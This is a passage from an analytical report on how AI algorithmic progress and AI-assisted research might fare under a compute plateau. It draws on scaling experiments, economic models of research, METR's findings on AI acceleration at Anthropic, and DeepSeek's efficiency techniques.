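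Gundlach's team found that the choice between SGD and AdamW barely affected the exponent, but newer experiments have found more scale dependence. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) tested optimisers whose advantage over AdamW grew with compute, to a gain of about 1.4 times, and found that methods that perform alike at small scale can perform differently at larger scales. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested model growth, in which a large model starts from the trained parameters of a smaller one. The best version reached a gain of 1.55 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain was still rising. These effects are much smaller than the Transformer's, but the second study measured its gain at about a thousand times the compute of the largest LSTM runs.

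None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason by rewarding correct answers. Forethought expects its gain to be scale-dependent, because a model that almost never solves a problem produces few successes to reward. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute, which would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result.

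### A test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classified seven well-known improvements as compute-dependent or compute-independent, which correspond roughly to scale-dependent and scale-invariant. They estimated the gain from each using published results and tested five of the seven on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters.

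| Improvement | Their classification | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
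| Rotary word positions | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Independent | not given | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when the model is running. FlashAttention performs the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves data around the chip more efficiently, which cut training time by 22 to 34 percent. Because it doesn't reduce the number of operations, its true gain by this measure is 1, so the measured 1.06 roughly indicates the noise in the experiment.

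The compute-dependent methods have the largest published gains. The two that the group tested hurt the smaller model and came close to matching the baseline in the larger one, but the group never observed a compute-dependent method beating it. The reported losses are also hard to reconcile with the reported gains. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's own definition should give a gain of at least 1.

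The compute-independent methods did not behave as their name suggests either, since their combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, they would help little in a large model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Each run also lasted 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000, so the gains may depend on how far training had progressed.

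The study qualifies the earlier ablations on one point. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added each improvement to an old model, whereas Gundlach's team removed each from a modern one. Separate gains may combine fairly well when researchers add improvements in the order they were introduced, and look too large only when researchers remove improvements from a system built around them.

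### The compute needed to find better methods

Running out of compute could also make new methods harder to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training stage of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total compute used in each original paper's experiments. Some needed little compute, such as the Transformer, whose paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine others used almost none, mostly because they rearranged the same arithmetic to run faster and needed only brief tests. Excluding these nine, the compute used to develop a new innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 per year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38.

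Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible if no group could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or own more than eight H100 chips. Either limit would have ruled out only about half. However, this count gives every innovation equal weight. Of the two that dominate Gundlach's reconstruction, the Transformer would have been well within the GPT-2 limit, but the Chinchilla study used about 10²³ FLOP, far more than GPT-2 needed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake about model sizes lasted until 2022 because it mattered little in smaller runs and because finding it required many large ones.

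The figures probably understate the total compute used to discover each innovation. They leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the innovation built on, and later tests at full scale, and they cover only what companies chose to publish. They may also overstate the compute that was needed, since researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to limit their use. Part of the growth may reflect larger budgets, because groups with more hardware also used more compute per innovation.

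Some of the innovations would also be less useful on a plateau. Several of those that used the fewest FLOP were ways to split one model across many chips, and one team tested its method on hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s. Such methods are most valuable when clusters are growing, so laboratories with a fixed stock of chips would have less need for new splitting methods.

A main disagreement is whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) draws on his research with Sanderson and colleagues. He argues that the biggest improvements need large amounts of compute to develop and check, because they look unpromising at small scale. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups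 can afford to train at full scale. Josephson answers that "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most researchers had a few years ago and enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects.

The LSTM experiments support Davidson on one point. The Transformer was already about eight times as efficient in models that took very little compute to train, and a few days of small runs were enough to measure its steeper slope. Researchers whose compute had stopped growing could look for steep slopes in the same way. But they could not confirm that a slope held at a scale nobody could reach, and practitioners say it often does not. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones.

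### Did research follow the compute?

The evidence so far suggests that algorithmic progress would slow sharply on a plateau. The strongest reply is that it all comes from a period when compute was growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out both positions in an appendix to their model of how AI could speed up AI research. The usual assumption is that

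C = A × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then always help. An extreme version of scale dependence is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. On a plateau, capability would stop at T².

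Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large scales, but suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods because compute was growing. Researchers have a reason to look for a method that is useful only at a hundred times today's compute if that compute will arrive in three or four years. If it never will, they have neither a reason to look for the method nor the means to check it. Under a lasting limit, they might instead develop methods that make better and better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever their circumstances make most profitable.

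Computer architects turned to energy efficiency after the processor stall, which gives this some support. Barnett also expects scarcity to push researchers to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas earlier, and use methods suited to systems that need less compute. Sanderson and colleagues predict a similar turn towards improvements that work at any scale.

The reply also answers a doubt that Anson Ho raised in his newsletter for Epoch AI. Researchers could make up for a lack of compute by finding many scale-invariant improvements, or methods with a steep slope that help at the compute they already have. Ho thinks both are probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them. If few people were looking, the fact that nobody has found them is weaker evidence that they are hard to find.

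Some people were looking for small-scale methods, though, since many university groups have always worked with little compute. Seven of Barnett's 36 innovations came from academia, including AdamW and FlashAttention. Yet the scale-invariant improvements in Gundlach's experiments added up to less than a tenfold gain over more than a decade. A field that put its full effort into small-scale methods would probably gain more, but this result makes it hard to believe that large gains were easy to find.

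Forethought gives another reason for caution about forecasting from past rates. If each level of compute makes new methods worth using, progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to progress at a fixed 10²⁷. If compute stopped growing at today's scale, laboratories would still have methods that only recently became useful and that few researchers have had the compute to study, so progress could continue for some time. It could also end sooner than the historical rate suggests, because nobody knows how many such methods there are.

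## Economic models of AI research when compute growth slows

Economists use a production function, an equation for how much output a given mix of inputs yields, to study what would happen if compute stopped growing while other inputs kept growing. They can hold compute fixed in the equation even though actual compute has kept growing.

### How research becomes capability

Most models of AI research have two stages. Human researchers, AI systems that do research work, and experimental compute together produce better algorithms. Those algorithms and training compute then produce more capable AI systems, which go back to work in the first stage. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues,

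yearly improvement in A = f(A, L, C, E, K) and C = g(A, T),

where A is the quality of the algorithms, L is human researchers, C is capability, E is experimental compute, K is the compute that runs the AI researchers and T is training compute. E, K and T all draw on the same stock of chips, so a frozen stock would limit all three at once. A helps to determine its own growth because earlier discoveries change how hard the next ones are. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has taken more and more research.

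Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if the shortage holds everything back. Researchers who are short of chips might design their trials more carefully or learn more from small ones, and labour would then be a substitute for compute. But if every idea has to pass a large trial run before anyone can use it, extra researchers only lengthen the queue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both cases:

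R = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

R is total research effort, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 if compute and labour are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much R rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with γ at 0.5.

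| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/n), where n is the factor by which labour increases. This is Amdahl's law for a program in which half the work can run in parallel, so adding labour cannot more than double the result.

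Whitfill and Wu also work out when AI systems that improve AI could set off ever-faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, this happens if extra research speeds up progress by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, discoveries would have to make later discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have started the acceleration without AI, which they find implausible.

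### Estimating substitution from laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to salaries. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, they were substituting compute for labour. Compute per employee rose by about 2.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in salaries relative to the price of compute, so the estimate of σ is about 2.58.

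They then repeated the estimate with compute measured in full-scale experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the laboratory's training runs. They reasoned that researchers can learn little about a model trained in 2024 from a trial that was large in 2018. Full-scale experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, and their price rose faster than salaries. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if researchers could do little without them. This version gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, adding researchers without adding full-scale experiments would not speed up research.

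The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments is constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the number actually varied. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

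The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, although they describe the results as similar.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and propose more direct tests. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents instead of staff to save money. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

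### If compute drives all algorithmic progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took the compute bottleneck as given and asked how much a slowdown would delay AI. They measured progress by the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

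horizon = F(A × T)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experimental compute helps. Researchers do not appear at all. When E grows at a steady exponential rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training compute grows as fast as experimental compute, then

growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

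where s is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1 percent rise in A × T. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a roughly constant rate, and both can be true only if s is constant. Halving the growth of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

Much of this result comes from leaving out labour. The team did this partly for simplicity, but it also rules out by assumption a takeoff driven by AI systems doing research. In an appendix, they give labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing algorithms, with σ equal to 1 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, because training compute still matters directly and human staff grow slowly. AI labour could grow much faster. With the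 same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old path.

To check that s is constant, the team used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The team tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, the results lay near parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 percent after a correction for the balance between model size and training data. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times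 as long.

This supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but it does not test the assumption that experimental compute alone produces better algorithms. The team also saw some flattening among the largest models and does not consider the test decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which have compute growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slowing. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

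### Time horizons in late 2026

The trend has since become much steeper. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure. METR puts the doubling time for November 2026 at about 3.6 months. If compute growth halved now and the horizon responded at once as Whitfill and colleagues predict, the doubling time would rise to 7.2 months. The table's example starts from a horizon of 20 hours and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

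| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the horizon in a year | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Time to reach a working month | 11 months | 22 months |
| Time to reach a working year | 24 months | 48 months |

If growth halved, the working-year horizon would arrive about two years later. But progress would only return to about its 2019–2025 pace, which few people considered slow at the time.

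The acceleration is also a problem for the model behind the example. If the horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute, a fall in the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 implies that compute growth should have risen from fourfold to about fifteenfold a year. Compute has not grown nearly that fast, so something else must have contributed to the acceleration. The model gives no way to predict how that contribution would change if compute plateaued.

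Reinforcement learning is one possible source of progress. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, inference compute and step-by-step reasoning. One index, based on coding problems that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Early in a compute plateau, developers could still gain by moving chips from ordinary training to reinforcement learning, but this gain would run out once most of the chips had moved.

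Some of the change may come from measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve relating a model's success rate to how long each task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its estimates for the strongest models are less certain than the older trend. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can check, and AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

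### Could AI progress speed itself up on fixed compute?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human staff or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three terms:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. The model assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. Capability is measured with Epoch AI's index, which builds on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. A regression of index scores on training compute suggests that the third term, the gain in index score from better algorithms, is about 6.5. This estimate treats better algorithms as worth the same as more compute,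 which is doubtful because many algorithmic improvements depend on scale. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

There is hardly any evidence on how much each point of AI capability raises researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues use two Claude models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. At 15 percent a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people are poor judges of their own speed. METR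 (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

The 15 percent threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training, and research effort triples, the return to research is ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But research effort may be more than tripling each year now that laboratories run many AI researchers, which would raise the threshold. If AI labour made up 10 percent of research spending and grew a hundredfold a year, while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would be about 20 percent.

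Another way to estimate the missing term gives a less favourable answer. Estimates from 2023 imply that each index point makes a given number of AI researchers about 15 to 30 percent more effective. The gain in total research effort is that figure multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. For this gain to reach 15 percent, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share.

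Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research money among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They conclude that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is probably too weak to sustain itself for now but is getting stronger.

Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration might fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating that process's compute use entirely would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations to occur first in work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

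The fuller model includes a slower loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue and the revenue buys more chips. Limits on electricity or a legal cap would break this loop, but a plateau caused by reluctant investors might not, because a laboratory with enough revenue could pay for the chips itself.

### AI labour can save compute, but it also uses it

AI researchers could ease a shortage of experimental compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on this skill with eight AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. Each task runs on one H100 chip, and 24 human researchers worked on the tasks with the same compute budgets as the models.

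Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline with 40 hours of chip time, and the best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the human researchers. Across 20 models released since 2023, compute efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. A laboratory whose experimental compute stopped growing could still run better experiments on the same chips, and each doubling of efficiency would be equivalent to half a year of compute growth at a fourfold annual rate.

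Those tasks differ greatly from research at a frontier laboratory. The gains in *TasteVal* came from shallow or moderate optimisation, with few new ideas, and the test does not cover the choice of which problem to work on. An experiment on a single chip also cannot show whether an improvement holds at large scale. The results suggest that AI can substitute for compute in small experiments, but they are weaker evidence about full-scale ones. That distinction determined whether Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was above 2 or near 0.

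AI systems that do research need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share must have started below 1 percent, so its growth will slow soon even if OpenAI keeps buying chips. If compute plateaued, each chip running a coding agent would be unavailable for experiments or training, and laboratories would have to decide whether another agent or another experiment was worth more.

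*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the choice between making AI more efficient and making it more capable. In the model, compute supplies AI labour, and research consists of many tasks that are all needed. Better technology reduces the compute that AI labour requires and lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Greater efficiency yields more AI labour from a fixed stock of chips, but if people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks will eventually limit the pace of research. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it captures only part of how a compute plateau would affect research.

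Returns to spending on AI labour also seem to diminish quickly, at least on one problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up training of the small GPT-2 model used in a public contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost around $2,500 for each further 1 percent of speed, and their returns diminished less.

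### What laboratories report about their own progress

The most direct evidence on whether labour can speed up AI research without faster compute growth comes from laboratories where AI already does much of the work. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

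Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

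METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check this finding, which is the one that matters most for a plateau.

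Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result still rules out strong versions of the compute bottleneck, because progress sped up when research labour accelerated and compute growth did not. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights on labour and compute, no finite increase in labour alone could double research effort. Davidson thinks that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that progress may depend on methods that only work at growing scale. Some of the acceleration may also have come from reinforcement learning making progress easier, without any extra research effort. Overall, he thinks a runaway acceleration on fixed compute has become more likely but is far from certain.

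Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A strong compute bottleneck could explain this, because extra AI labour would not speed up progress much while compute grew at its usual rate. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

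The contrast between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be partly due to differences in how they work and how they measure progress. Both were also adding compute throughout. The acceleration at Anthropic shows that more research labour can speed up progress while the stock of chips is growing at its usual rate. It is unclear from this evidence how much of the gain would remain if the stock stopped growing and the AI researchers had to compete with experiments for the same chips.

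## Laboratories that already work with less compute

Some AI developers have worked for years with far less compute than the leading American laboratories, and their choices are the most direct evidence of what researchers do when chips are short. Chinese companies are the clearest case because their shortage came partly from a government decision. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. Economists could treat these restrictions as a natural experiment, like the switch to multicore chips for Swedish firms, though a messier one.

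According to an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. But Chinese compute has kept growing, so these laboratories are short of chips only compared with their rivals, and their situation is more like slower growth than a fixed supply of chips.

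### DeepSeek's efficiency methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed accounts of its methods. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first export rules, does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

**Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores every expert, keeps the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If the model keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a correction to each expert's score. The correction falls slightly after a training step in which the expert was overloaded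 and rises after one in which it was underused. Mixture of experts may also save more compute as models grow, but experimental results conflict.

**Compressed attention memory.** While a model writes, it stores a key and a value (two lists of numbers that attention uses) for every earlier token, so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, the cache, grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek keeps one short list, c, instead:

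c = W_down × h, keys = W_k × c, values = W_v × c.

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the three W matrices are learned. The model rebuilds the keys and values from c when it needs them, which takes some extra arithmetic but saves a lot of memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 percent.

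**Low-precision arithmetic.** Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large number can force a whole matrix onto a scale that rounds its small numbers to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group. The H800 chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's program therefore moves the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

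**Communication-aware code.** The experts sit on different chips, and in V3 sending tokens between them took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that a chip computes for one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. Chips in the same server exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second, but the links between servers carry only 50, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The program sends the token once to each server over the slow link, then passes it on inside the server over the fast one. In the time one slow transfer takes, the fast link can serve 160/50 = 3.2 experts in each server, so a token could reach up to 13 experts on four servers without extra delay.

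*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next generation of models, works out when communication stops mattering. If a chip performs C operations a second and its link carries B bytes a second, the link causes no delay as long as

C / B ≤ operations needed / bytes sent.

In the larger model, V4-Pro, processing one token in one expert takes 6 × h × d operations and 3 × h bytes of communication, where h is the width of the expert and d = 3,072 is the width of the model. The ratio is 2d = 6,144 operations per byte, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a link of about 163 gigabytes a second, and a faster link would help little. An export rule that only slows the links between chips would therefore do less harm to a developer that had code like this. The newest version of DeepSeek's code ran ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as well-tuned alternatives, and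 DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips.

The computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of a text's length. V4 reduces it with sparse attention. In some layers, the model merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and ranks the merged entries with a scoring step that takes little compute. It then attends fully only to the highest-ranked few, plus the most recent tokens in uncompressed form. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry but attend to all the merged entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token and 10 percent as much cache as the previous model, V3.2.

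DeepSeek also saved compute in reinforcement learning, the stage that produced R1, its 2025 reasoning model. The usual method trains a second model to predict how well an answer should score, so that the main model can learn from answers that do better or worse than expected. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek's method drops this second model and instead generates a group of answers to the same question, then compares each answer's score with the group's scores.

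None of this replaced the Transformer, and DeepSeek used much of what it saved to build larger models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, up from 37 billion for V3. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, up from 14.8 trillion. If training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, it almost tripled in less than a year and a half (49/37 × 33/14.8 ≈ 3.0). Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, went further with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). These laboratories worked on efficiency to keep scaling, which would be much harder with a frozen stock of chips.

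### What the training costs leave out

V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the much-quoted cost of $5.576 million. That figure covers only chip time, so it excludes salaries and data, and DeepSeek notes that it also excludes earlier research and trial runs. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, and the figure excludes the cost of training that model too.

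*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of other companies' R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of the models each company released, with assumptions about chip prices and the fraction of peak speed that chips reach during training.

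| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies with budgets a few percent the size of OpenAI's still spent more than three-quarters of their money on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If DeepSeek divided its money in a similar way, its total research spending would be roughly $25 million to $58 million, based on the cost of the V3 run.

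MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is uncertain. Excluding the company's video models lowers the estimate to 12.2 percent, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on video. The shares also measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting.

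### How far behind these laboratories are

On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro model is three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4-Pro looked comparable to models only two months old. CAISI chose its own tests in advance and included two that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a mathematics competition, V4-Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored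 100 percent. V4-Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

By December the gap looked smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December the best model with freely downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only public models, and the leading laboratories may have had stronger ones in private. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind even though Amazon is one of the largest spenders on data centres, which shows that plenty of compute does not guarantee a strong model.

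The gap is wider in some skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the earlier Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking. Even there, open models have been catching up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier British estimate that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

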